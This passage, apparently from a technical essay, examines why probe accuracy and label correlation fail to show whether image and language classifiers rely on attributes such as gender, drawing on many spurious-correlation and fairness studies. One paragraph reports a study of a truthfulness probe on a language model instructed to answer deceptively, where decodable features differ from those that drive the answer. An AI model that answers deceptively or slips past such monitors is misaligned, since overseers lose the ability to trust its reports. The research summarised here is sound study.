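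A linear probe can easily end up in this position. It adds a constant to its weighted sum and predicts "yes" if the result is above zero. If the weights are close to zero and the constant is negative, it predicts "no" for everyone and scores the base rate without using the embedding. Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, found signs of something similar in a full network trained on all 40 CelebA attributes. When the network predicted the more common value of an unbalanced attribute, maps of the image regions it used often highlighted only the corners of the picture, or nothing. They concluded that such predictions depend mainly on the constant.

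A base-rate score for narrow eyes is therefore not surprising. In *Facial Attributes*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) compared several classifiers with a trivial one that always predicts the more common value. The trivial classifier averaged about 80% accuracy over the 40 attributes. On narrow eyes, it beat a well-known earlier system that, much like a probe, trained linear classifiers on features from a face-recognition network. Networks trained directly on each attribute beat the trivial classifier on all 40, so the pictures do contain some information about narrow eyes.

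A base-rate score also doesn't prove that the embedding lacks the attribute. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network with extra weight on the rarer value of each attribute. The share of pale-skinned people it missed fell from 49.1% to 4.8%, although it wrongly labelled 14.7% of the others as pale, up from 0.7%. Ordinary training had left much of the available information unused because using it would hardly have improved accuracy. A probe trained without such weights might also leave information unused. The stable scores for narrow eyes and pale skin therefore give little evidence that BFR preserved those attributes, since the probes scored close to the base rate to begin with.

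The 61.4% gender accuracy under LfF with BFR also equals the base rate, but this doesn't show that BFR removed gender from these embeddings. The figure is an average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. A probe that always predicted "woman" would score 61.4% every time, so the three probes were not all doing that. At least one scored lower, and the average matches the base rate by coincidence. A classifier can score below the base rate and still carry information about gender, as the rule "blond means woman, anything else means man" showed earlier.

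Balanced accuracy would make these cases easier to interpret, but it can also mislead. In *Improving Evaluation of Facial Attribute Prediction Models*, Lingenfelter and Hand (2021) trained a model that reached 88.4% balanced accuracy on CelebA, close to the best published results, by finding as many positive cases as possible while also producing many false positives. They recommend the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right. They also found several attributes too subjective or too poorly labelled for any model to predict reliably.

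### What the raw scores hide

To summarise the many-attribute comparison, Deng and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between an attribute's two ranks and there are n attributes without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

They ranked the attributes by their correlation with "male" and by raw probe accuracy. For the six training methods, ρ was between −0.01 and +0.12 without BFR and between −0.80 and −0.26 with it.

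The base rates undermine the conclusion that the original embeddings had no special connection with gender and that BFR then selectively removed whatever was related to it. If every probe had learned nothing and simply scored the base rate, ranking the twelve base rates against the correlations with "male" would give a ρ of −0.65 (computed here). This is because the attributes least related to gender happen to be mostly rare ones, such as pale skin, for which always guessing "no" is usually right. Negative values like those under BFR could therefore arise if the penalty made every probe worse, whether or not the attribute had anything to do with gender.

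The values near zero are just as misleading. Subtracting the base rate from each of the ordinary model's scores raises the rank correlation with "male" from 0.12 to about 0.89 (again computed here). Lipstick scores 37 points above the base rate and gender 32, while narrow eyes, pale skin and blurry pictures are all within one point of it. A naive reader would take this as strong evidence that the embedding is organised around gender.

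But the attributes also differ in difficulty. The error rates that Zhang and colleagues report for their reweighted network allow a rough check on this, because that network was trained directly on all the attributes. Its balanced accuracy on the twelve attributes has a rank correlation of about 0.59 with their relation to gender. Even this network classifies lipstick more accurately than narrow eyes. Some of the pattern in the blond-hair network therefore probably reflects how visible and consistently labelled the attributes are.

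### Ranking the changes

Comparing each probe with the probe for the same attribute on the penalised backbone avoids much of this problem. Both measurements use the same test pictures, labels and base rate, so the change between them cannot come from one attribute being rarer or harder than another.

Across the twelve changes for ordinary training, the size of the drop has a rank correlation of about 0.87 with the correlations in the table (Σd² = 38, giving 1 − 228/1,716). Deng and colleagues report rank correlations only for the raw accuracies, so this figure is calculated here from their published table. If they did swap "young" and "attractive", it becomes 0.88. The same calculation gives values from about 0.85 to 0.94 for the other five training methods.

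Comparing changes in accuracy still has a weakness, because a probe already near the base rate can't fall much further. The drop for narrow eyes was bound to be small whatever BFR did to the embedding. One way around this is to calculate the share of its advantage over the base rate that each probe lost. Eight of the twelve probes started at least three points above the base rate. Of these, the probe for open mouths lost none of its advantage; those for brown hair, black hair and attractiveness lost about a fifth; those for youth, makeup and lipstick lost about a third; and the one for gender lost 41%. The rank correlation for these eight is about 0.95, so the pattern isn't just a result of some probes starting near the base rate.

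The changes suggest that BFR mainly weakened something connected with gender, but it is less clear what. The lipstick probe's accuracy fell by almost as much as the gender probe's, and either probe may have been partly detecting the other attribute. By the formula in the previous section, a probe that classified gender with 93.2% accuracy and predicted lipstick for every face it classified as female would be right about lipstick roughly 84% of the time, if its errors were independent of lipstick. The actual lipstick probe scored 89.2%. Pulling the men's and women's averages together would weaken both probes, whether or not they were partly detecting each other's attribute.

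BFR also reduced probe accuracy for attributes that are only weakly correlated with gender. The probe for open mouths lost 13.2 points on the backbone trained with DebiAN, a method that searches for unknown biases during training, although its accuracy rose slightly under ordinary training. The black hair probe's largest loss was 9.9 points, with DFR, a method that freezes the backbone and retrains the head on balanced data. Its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 73.1%, which is barely better than guessing, since the base rate is 72.8%. Deng and colleagues say these losses limit any claim that BFR preserves other information. They also warn that a low correlation between two labels does not mean that a network stores the attributes in separate directions of the embedding.

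The many-attribute form leaves out the task label, which matters for an attribute like black hair. Black hair has a correlation of only 0.111 with gender, but it is clearly related to the blond-hair task. Part of its loss may come from changes in how the network represents hair colour, which the correlation with gender does not measure.

The study also found that BFR changed the probe scores much more than the network's hair-colour accuracy. With DFR and with GroupDRO, a method described below, BFR made lipstick and makeup much harder to read from the embedding, reducing the probes' accuracy by 15 to 28 points. But when Deng and colleagues regrouped the test pictures by lipstick, makeup, age or attractiveness, accuracy on hair colour with and without BFR differed by only about one point.

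### The same probe score, different behaviour

The simpler form of the check performs worse. The table compares GroupDRO with the other methods, all without BFR. Sagawa and colleagues proposed GroupDRO for the blond-hair task. It uses the gender annotations during training to minimise the loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a network, finds its mistakes, and gives those pictures more weight in a second round of training.

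| Training method | Gender probe | Worst-group accuracy, original head | Worst-group accuracy, fresh head trained on the biased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% | 43.9% | 40.0% |
| LfF | 90.6% | 58.7% | 44.8% |
| JTT | 93.4% | 81.1% | 36.5% |
| DFR | 91.9% | 80.6% | 42.2% |
| DebiAN | 92.8% | 64.4% | 45.4% |
| GroupDRO | 92.5% | 86.3% | 40.7% |

The correlation between gender and hair colour is the same for all six networks, and their gender probe accuracies are within three points of each other. An auditor with only these two measurements would have to reach the same conclusion about the ordinary network and the GroupDRO network. Yet the ordinary network misclassifies more than half of the pictures in its worst group, while the GroupDRO network misclassifies about one in seven in its own. The JTT network has the highest probe accuracy and nearly twice the worst-group accuracy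 of the ordinary network.

This is strong evidence that a high probe score and a high correlation do not predict how badly a network performs on the rare group. It is weaker evidence about whether the network uses gender. Deng and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not establish that GroupDRO's original head uses gender causally. The results also do not establish that it doesn't, because a head could do well on blond men by using gender, for example by requiring less evidence of blondness to classify a man as blond. Only a test that changes gender could rule that out.

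### What a fresh head can do

The last column of the table comes from a stress test in which Deng and colleagues discarded each network's head, kept the backbone frozen, and trained a new linear head on the ordinary training set, where blond men are rare. With GroupDRO's backbone, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.3% to 40.7%, compared with 40.0% for the ordinary backbone. The standard deviations over the three seeds were 2.5 and 1.5 points, so the 0.7-point difference is not meaningful.

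Much of GroupDRO's advantage evidently depended on its original head. A new head trained on the biased data performed poorly, even on GroupDRO's backbone. When Deng and colleagues instead trained new heads on a balanced selection of validation pictures, worst-group accuracy reached 81.3% with the GroupDRO backbone and 83.3% with the ordinary one. Both backbones' embeddings contained enough information about hair colour to classify the rare group well, but a new head's accuracy on that group depended heavily on how they trained it.

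Developers often reuse a backbone and train only a new head for their own data. High gender-probe accuracy is a reason for caution in such cases, even if the current model performs well in every group. The results with BFR are consistent with this. For GroupDRO, the BFR penalty lowered the gender probe's accuracy from 92.5% to 72.2% and raised the fresh head's worst-group accuracy from 40.7% to 64.1%. Across all twelve backbones, six with BFR and six without, fresh heads tended to have higher worst-group accuracy when the gender probe was less accurate (rank correlation about −0.73, computed here).

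The relationship is loose, however. Combined with DFR, BFR lowered gender probe accuracy to 67.5%, lower than for GroupDRO, but the fresh head still reached only 44.4%. The twelve backbones are also not independent, because half of them share a penalty that might help for reasons other than hiding gender.

Deng and colleagues caution that the balanced and biased heads differed in their optimisation method as well as their data, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of biased data alone. They also do not attribute the fall from 86.3% to 40.7% purely to gender, because a fresh head's accuracy also depends on how much information about hair colour the backbone provides and how easily training can find it. They add that three seeds give only a rough idea of the uncertainty.

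The risk also depends on the next task. When Deng and colleagues froze the blond-hair backbones and trained new heads to recognise smiling, BFR raised GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% but lowered JTT's from 71.3% to 68.0%. They suggest that gender-related information may be partly useful for recognising smiles, so suppressing it does not necessarily help.

Freezing the backbone also matters. In another test, they resumed ordinary training of the whole network on the biased pictures. After 30 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy had fallen from 86.3% to 42.6% for GroupDRO and from 88.0% to 44.4% for the version with BFR. The BFR version had therefore lost most of the protection it showed when only a fresh head was trained.

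## Why encoding an attribute and using it come apart

GroupDRO and ordinary training gave nearly the same gender-probe score and very different behaviour, which is possible because neither measurement involves the head.

### Two heads on one backbone

Let y be the label, a the attribute and z the embedding. The correlation depends only on y and a, and the probe's accuracy depends only on z and a. A linear head predicts "blond" when w · z + b is above zero, where w is the weights and b is a constant. With any other w, the auditor would get the same two numbers, although the head might use gender much more or not at all.

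An invented embedding has two coordinates. The first is +1 for blond people and −1 for everyone else, and the second is +1 for women and −1 for men. A gender probe can score 100% using only the second coordinate. Head A has weights (1, 0) and head B has weights (0.6, 0.8), and neither has a constant term.

| Person | Embedding | Output of head A | Output of head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 |
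| Blond man | (1, −1) | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Non-blond woman | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Non-blond man | (−1, −1) | −1.0 | −1.4 |

Changing only a person's gender moves the second coordinate by 2. This changes head A's output by 2 × 0 = 0 and head B's by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which is enough to reverse head B's prediction in all four rows. Head B is in effect a gender classifier. If the classes are balanced and hair colour matches gender for 95% of people, head B is right 95% of the time but always wrong about blond men and non-blond women, while head A is always right. For both heads, the correlation between gender and hair colour is then 0.9 and the probe accuracy is 100%.

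Reliance can also be partial. Suppose the first coordinate is a graded measure of how blond the hair looks. At a score of 2, head B outputs 2.0 for a woman and 0.4 for a man, so it predicts "blond" either way. Gender changes head B's output for everyone, but it changes the prediction only for people whose first coordinate is between about −1.33 and 1.33.

Probe accuracy and attribute–label correlation would still predict reliance if training on correlated data usually produced something like head B, but the result of training also depends on things that neither number measures. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, simulated 1,000 training examples in which a label and an attribute agreed 90% of the time. The label and the attribute each had their own coordinate, the attribute's was five times larger in scale,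 and the remaining coordinates were noise. A linear classifier trained in the ordinary way relied heavily on the attribute, because a large coordinate needs only a small weight and training favours small weights.

Holstege and colleagues then "whitened" the same data, transforming the coordinates so that they were uncorrelated and had equal variance. When the examples outnumbered the coordinates, a classifier trained on the whitened data was almost perfect in every group, even on test data where the attribute no longer correlated with the label. Whitening is reversible in that case, so every linear probe on the original data has an exact equivalent on the whitened data. A linear probe could therefore decode the attribute as well as before, and the attribute's correlation with the label was unchanged, but the trained classifier relied on it much less.

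### The same embeddings with a new head

Retraining the last layer of a real network has a similar effect. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced DFR, the head-retraining method from the previous section. They replaced the heads of ordinarily trained ResNet-50 networks with new linear heads fitted to validation images, with equal numbers from each group. To use more of the data, they fitted ten heads to different balanced samples and averaged the weights.

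The method was tested on CelebA and on Waterbirds, which consists of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the Waterbirds training data, 95% of the birds appear on the background that matches their habitat.

| Dataset | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Average, original head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
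| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |

Retraining the head did not change the backbone, so a gender probe on the CelebA network would score the same before and after. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem lies less in the features a network extracts than in how its head weights them.

The correlation is less clear-cut in this experiment because the new head learned from balanced pictures, in which gender and hair colour are uncorrelated. An auditor who used those pictures would calculate a correlation of zero. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared networks trained on the same correlated pictures. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with GroupDRO. When both backbones were given new heads trained on balanced data, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively.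 GroupDRO had evidently improved the head and not the backbone's encoding of the birds.

Kirichenko and colleagues also give a direct counterexample to the check. They made images whose top half showed a 0 or a 1 and whose bottom half showed something harder to tell apart, such as a 7 or a 9, or a coat or a dress. In one version of the training data, both halves matched the label every time. The networks trained on it used only the top half and scored 0% in the worst group when the halves disagreed. Yet a linear classifier trained on balanced data could read the bottom half from the embeddings with high accuracy, so the check would wrongly suggest that the networks relied on it. The exception was the hardest version, with cars and trucks at the bottom, where the networks learned much less about the bottom half when the top matched the label every time.

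Better accuracy in the worst group doesn't prove that a new head has stopped using the spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to a skin-cancer classifier. In its training data, nearly half of the benign pictures showed a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones did. DFR raised accuracy on malignant pictures without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. But the new head still recognised 95.8% of benign pictures with a patch and only 77.7% of those without one. Using maps of image regions, which they concede may be inaccurate, Le and colleagues found that some coordinates of the embedding responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The new head kept some of these coordinates.

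Last-layer retraining is still widely used. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that it helps mainly because the new head's training data are better balanced across groups. When those data were as unbalanced as the original training set, retraining gave no improvement over the original head. This fits the results for fresh heads in the previous section.

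### Attributes that could not have helped

An embedding can also encode an attribute that was of no use in training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the answers apart. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs with mixed tenses. They did the same for whether the subject was singular or plural, and separately for the object.

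They then froze all the networks and probed the sentence embeddings for each property, on separate data where guessing would score 50%. The words that revealed the answer were different in the probe's training and test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them. These are the probe accuracies for one of their designs, which reads each sentence in both directions and averages the results.

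| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varied | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Probe accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task. Much of the encoding came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, since accuracy dropped sharply when training began from random vectors. Even then, the probes beat chance by about the same margin in both conditions.

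The control was imperfect because the automatic rule for finding past-tense sentences agreed with the probing benchmark's own labels 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got through. An artificial task avoided this problem. The networks had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random, so it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance. This also held in three other versions of the task, including one where c appeared whenever the answer was "yes" and the network could have used it as a shortcut. Smaller networks encoded the irrelevant letter less well, which suggests that spare capacity is one reason networks keep such information.

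This means an auditor cannot take a high probe score as a sign that an attribute mattered in training. It does not test the full check, which also requires the attribute to correlate with the label, because tense had no such correlation in the control data. Ravichander and colleagues used older network designs and left transformers, the basis of current language models, to later work. Their conclusion has held up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode, and *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying how language models represent upcoming choices, cites the 2020 experiments as part of the basis for its methods.

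Recent language models provide similar cases. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had chosen the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the model's final layer picked the right one 73.9% of the time. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in a model instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the model's activations down into thousands of features, then listed the 200 most aligned with the probe and the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only 22 features were on both lists. Removing features that were on both changed the answer for up to 27% of statements. Removing the same number of features that were only on the probe's list changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

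### When the score moves the wrong way

If a probe score tracked reliance, making a model less biased should lower it. In several studies it rose instead.

Mendelson and Belinkov tested this with BERT and the word-overlap cue described earlier. Models trained on sentence pairs tend to assume that the second sentence follows from the first if it reuses the same words. They then fail on pairs such as "The judge behind the singer laughed" and "The singer laughed". Debiasing methods train a weak second model to pick up such cues and make the main model concentrate on the examples the weak model gets wrong. One method multiplies the main model's loss on each example by

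(1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct answer and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 2, an example on which the weak model is 90% confident of the right answer counts for only 0.01 of its normal weight, while one on which it is 50% confident counts for 0.25.

The table compares ordinary training with a version of this method. Compression is the code-length measure from earlier; a higher value means a probe can extract the cue more easily. The last column is accuracy on pairs where the cue gives the wrong answer.

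| Cue | Training | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | Ordinary | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Same words | Debiased | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |
| Same words in the same order | Ordinary | 3.2 | 91.3% | 6.5% |
| Same words in the same order | Debiased | 4.7 | 95.1% | 57.6% |

The debiased models did far better on the misleading pairs, and their embeddings encoded the cue more strongly. Raising γ from 1 to 4 also made the cue progressively easier to extract. General linguistic information did not become much easier to extract, so the change was fairly specific to the cue. A plausible reason is that a model has to detect overlap to discount it when it is misleading, but the study did not test this.

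The pattern had exceptions. Mendelson and Belinkov compared robustness with extractability in seven combinations of dataset and cue. The correlation was between 0.29 and 0.76 in six and −0.26 in the other, but each comparison included only six to eight models. On another dataset, two methods made models more robust while making the cue harder to extract. Their 2021 results concern methods that correct predictions. BFR, the 2026 penalty discussed in the previous section, acts directly on the embedding and did lower the gender probe's accuracy.

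Probe accuracy can also fall during ordinary training on a biased task. Izmailov and colleagues probed many pretrained image networks for gender before and after training them to recognise blond hair. In many cases, gender became harder to predict from the embedding. None of these networks exceeded 51% accuracy in its worst group, so the drop in probe accuracy did not mean that they classified the rare group well.

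### Using gender to equalise outcomes

In one case from fairness training, a rising probe score does reflect use of the attribute. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues studied networks trained for demographic parity in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022). Demographic parity requires a classifier to give positive decisions to the same share of each group. One common method takes the difference between the average predicted probabilities for men and women, squares it, and adds it to the training loss with a weight λ. A larger λ pushes the network harder to equalise the averages.

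Lohaus and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CelebA for 72 pairs of a target and a protected attribute, using twelve values of λ for each pair. They then probed the embeddings for the protected attribute. Probe accuracy tended to rise with λ in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive", the accuracy of the gender probe rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

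An invented example shows why a network might encode gender more strongly in order to equalise outcomes. Suppose a network's scores are spread evenly from −1 to 3 for women and from −3 to 1 for men, and a score above zero leads to a positive decision. Then 75% of women and 25% of men get one. The network can equalise the two shares by lowering every woman's score by 1 and raising every man's by 1, so that both groups run from −2 to 2 and half of each group gets a positive decision. To do so it has to know who is a woman and who is a man. In symbols, the adjusted score is

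F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

where f is the original score and g is the network's estimate of gender, here 0 for women and 1 for men. The adjustment in the example has a₁ = 2 and a₂ = −1. A woman with an original score of 0.5 ends up at −0.5 and is turned down, while a man with the same original score ends up at 1.5 and is accepted.

To see whether real networks behave this way, Lohaus and colleagues trained a separate network with two heads, one for f and one for g. They chose a₁ and a₂ so that the formula reproduced the decisions of a network trained for parity. For the "attractive" task, the formula matched that network about as closely as two parity-trained networks match each other when they differ only in random seed. They then replaced each person's value of g with the median value for the other gender. For the fairest networks, this changed up to 30% of decisions, while retraining with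 a different seed changed about 7%.

This is good evidence that those networks used gender, but it is indirect because the swap was made in the two-headed imitation. Lohaus and colleagues say the test cannot identify individuals whom the original network treated differently. When training had reduced the disparity only slightly, as in one experiment on smiling, few decisions changed and the test was inconclusive. The researchers also do not expect the result to hold for methods that try to remove the protected attribute from the embedding. They claim that some parity methods on some datasets treat people differently by gender, and argue that this would often be unlawful in the United States even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group.

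An auditor who suspected from the 98% probe score that these networks relied on gender would therefore have been right, but could easily have misunderstood the effect. The networks apparently used gender to counteract a tendency to favour one group, whereas an auditor would ordinarily suspect that a network uses gender to favour that group, because gender correlates with the label. A probe score cannot distinguish these two uses.

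### Attributes that a probe misses

A probe can also fail to find an attribute that the network uses. The simplest example is "exclusive or", a rule that is true when exactly one of two things is true. Suppose a layer inside a network has two coordinates, z₁ and z₂, each equal to 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The attribute is present when the coordinates differ. The next layer computes

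h₁ = max(0, z₁ − z₂) and h₂ = max(0, z₂ − z₁)

and the network bases its decision on the sum of the two.

| z₁ | z₂ | Attribute | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | present | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | present | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum equals 1 exactly when the attribute is present, so the decision depends entirely on the attribute. But neither z₁ nor z₂ alone gives any information about the attribute. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, would give both coordinates a weight of zero and score 50%. Even the best straight line gets only three of the four combinations right. A probe with a small hidden layer could score 100%, and so could a linear probe placed one layer later. Ravichander and colleagues' string task has the same structure, since the answer depends on whether two first letters match, and neither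 letter alone reveals the answer.

This failure is less of a worry at the layer just before a linear head. If the head's output tends to be higher for women than for men, a cut-off on that output is a linear probe that beats chance, so a well-trained linear probe with enough data should also beat chance. The probe needs the whole embedding as input, not just the head's output. In the demographic-parity example, the final scores run from −2 to 2 for both groups, so nobody could guess gender from the score, even though gender had decided many of the outcomes.

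These cases qualify the common claim that extractability is necessary but not sufficient for use. It is clearly not sufficient. Elazar and Goldberg argued that it is necessary, which is correct if "extractable" means that the embedding contains any information about the attribute. This is why Ravichander and colleagues say that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. But an auditor measures what one kind of probe can extract from limited data, and a network may use an attribute that this probe can't extract. The case for necessity is even weaker at earlier layers, since many networks have connections that skip layers, and information missing from one layer can reach the output by another route.

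Philosophers draw a related distinction between carrying information and representing something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, doing so enables reliable behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman leaves open whether all four are necessary. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but someone navigating by the map doesn't use that information. A probe score is mainly evidence about the first condition.

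### Readable information and distances

Some systems compare embeddings, as when a face search returns the pictures closest to a query. An attribute affects such a system through the distances between embeddings, which a probe doesn't measure. If gender shifts one coordinate by 0.01 and nothing else affects that coordinate, a linear probe can read gender perfectly, but the coordinate hardly changes which pictures are closest.

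Truong found a gap of this kind in November 2026, in a study of training rather than of sensitive attributes. Truong trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 and saved copies, called checkpoints, at various stages. The aim was to find checkpoints from different training runs that were in the same state, meaning they would respond alike to the same disturbance. To disturb them, Truong temporarily tripled weight decay, a setting that shrinks a network's weights during training. A checkpoint's response was highly repeatable after 500 steps. Differences between checkpoints accounted for about 93% of the relevant variation, and random noise accounted for the rest.

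Truong then described each checkpoint with fifteen numbers summarising its weights, activations and gradients. Within a training run, these numbers helped predict how a checkpoint would respond, after allowing for its losses and the overall size of its weights. But they did not reliably help match checkpoints from different runs. Adding them to the matching procedure seemed to reduce the gap between matched checkpoints' responses by 16.1%, but Truong then shuffled the part of the fifteen numbers that the losses and weight size could not predict, and the improvement was at least as large in 30 of 100 shuffles.

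The study gives another reason not to infer use from a probe score, because information that a decoder can extract may not help a procedure that relies on similarity. But its direct evidence is limited to one small architecture and one task, and its fifteen numbers describe whole checkpoints, while an auditor's embeddings describe individual people. Truong also found that the matching test could reliably detect a signal only if it was about eight times as strong as the one measured in the real data, so a weaker link between the descriptors and the responses across runs remains possible.

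## Comparing the attribute's direction with the classifier's

A probe score does not take the classifier head into account, but an auditor who has trained a linear probe can easily compare the probe with the head. Both are lists of weights over the same coordinates, so the auditor can check, without further training, whether they point in similar directions.

### The cosine between two sets of weights

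If w is the head's weights and p is the probe's, the cosine similarity between them is

cos(w, p) = (w · p) / (‖w‖ ‖p‖)

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. When a head has separate weights for "blond" and "not blond", w is the difference between the two sets, since only that difference decides the prediction.

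In the invented embedding from the previous section, the gender probe has weights (0, 1). Its cosine is 0 with head A, which ignores gender, and 0.8 with head B, which depends on it. The probe's accuracy was 100% in both cases, so the two heads can be told apart by the cosine but not by accuracy.

Cosines in real networks tend to look small. With 2,048 coordinates, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02, so a value of 0.2 can be far from chance. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) measured the chance level by comparing the heads of unrelated tasks. Its networks classified fetal ultrasound pictures into four standard views. Probes on the frozen embeddings recognised the scanner model with 76.8% accuracy, yet the weights for views and scanners had consistently low cosines. The cosines rose when the researchers selected training pictures so that about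 70% of those for each view came from one scanner, but stayed within the chance range when the data were balanced.

The cosine between the attribute's direction and the classifier's is only as reliable as the attribute's probe. In a network that predicted premature birth, the weights for birth weight aligned strongly with those for the prediction, but the birth-weight probe scored only 21.4%. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* dismisses that cosine as meaningless because the probe had barely detected birth weight.

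### Alignment in small language models

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a student-workshop paper at a computational linguistics conference, compared two probes with each other. Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data with one of three shortcuts:

- **Capitalisation:** in SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, negative examples were in capitals and positive ones in lower case.
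- **Speaker prefix:** positive SST-2 examples began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".
- **Word overlap:** in MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the cue was again words that the two sentences share. This shortcut occurs naturally, and Singh strengthened it by choosing which pairs to include.

At every 10% of training, Singh fitted two linear probes at each layer, one for the task label and one for the shortcut. Correlation-Dependent Representational Entanglement (CDRE) is the absolute value of the cosine between the two probes' weights. Singh compared CDRE with the robustness gap, which is accuracy on test data where the shortcut always works minus accuracy on "clean" data where the shortcut is absent or uninformative.

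The gap widened as the shortcut became more common in training. When 99% of the training examples had the capitalisation shortcut, Llama's clean accuracy was 49.0%, down from 93.2% without it, and Gemma's was 60.2%, down from 91.8%. CDRE in the later layers of these models was roughly 0.25 to 0.35, compared with roughly 0.05 to 0.15 for the other two shortcuts. The published CDRE curves all come from models trained at 99%, so they show how alignment changed during training but not how it changed with the shortcut's prevalence.

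Singh then added a penalty to the training loss to discourage alignment between the two probes' directions in the last layer. The table compares this with ordinary training and JTT, all at 99% and with a larger SST-2 training set than before.

| Shortcut | Model | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, penalty | Clean accuracy, JTT | Gap, ordinary | Gap, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
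| Capitalisation | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% | 30.2 | 20.3 |
| Capitalisation | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% | 37.4 | 27.3 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% | 15.0 | 4.8 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 13.0 | 2.6 |

For capitalisation, the penalty cut the final CDRE from 0.28 to 0.07 in Llama and from 0.23 to 0.05 in Gemma. For the speaker prefix, CDRE was already below 0.01 and the penalty didn't help. Singh concludes that CDRE separates harmful shortcuts from those that are merely present, and can predict when such a penalty is worth using.

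The speaker-prefix results fit only half of that conclusion. Probes recovered the prefix almost perfectly while CDRE stayed near zero, so the two measures differ. But the ordinary Llama model still did 14 points worse without the prefix, almost the same gap as for word overlap. CDRE was therefore near zero even though the model used the shortcut.

This can happen because CDRE leaves out the head. In the invented embedding, a hair-colour probe trained on balanced data would have weights (1, 0), and the gender probe has weights (0, 1). Their cosine is 0 whether the network has head A or head B. To assess a particular classifier, an auditor should therefore compare the attribute probe with that classifier's weights. High CDRE in a late layer may still be informative, because earlier layers may already have used the shortcut to estimate the label.

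The mitigation results are also preliminary. All four improvements are exactly 10.0 points, which is surprising across two models and two tasks. The main results use one random seed, and the plots of other seeds are labelled "illustrative". The SST-2 probes in the first experiments drew on a pool of only 100 examples, far fewer than the number of coordinates in a hidden state, so their weights were probably noisy.

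### Alignment caused by the class mix

Deng and colleagues found a more basic problem in their own alignment index, the Inter-class Bias-alignment Metric Index (IBMI), which uses average embeddings instead of probe weights. The index measures how far the class averages spread along the line joining the averages of the two attribute groups, as a share of the class averages' greatest spread in any direction. With two classes, this equals the squared cosine of the angle between that line and the line joining the class averages.

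Suppose class 0 has its average at (0, 0) and class 1 at (1, 0), and the attribute makes no difference within either class. Class 1 contains 80% of the people with the attribute and 20% of those without it. The group averages are then

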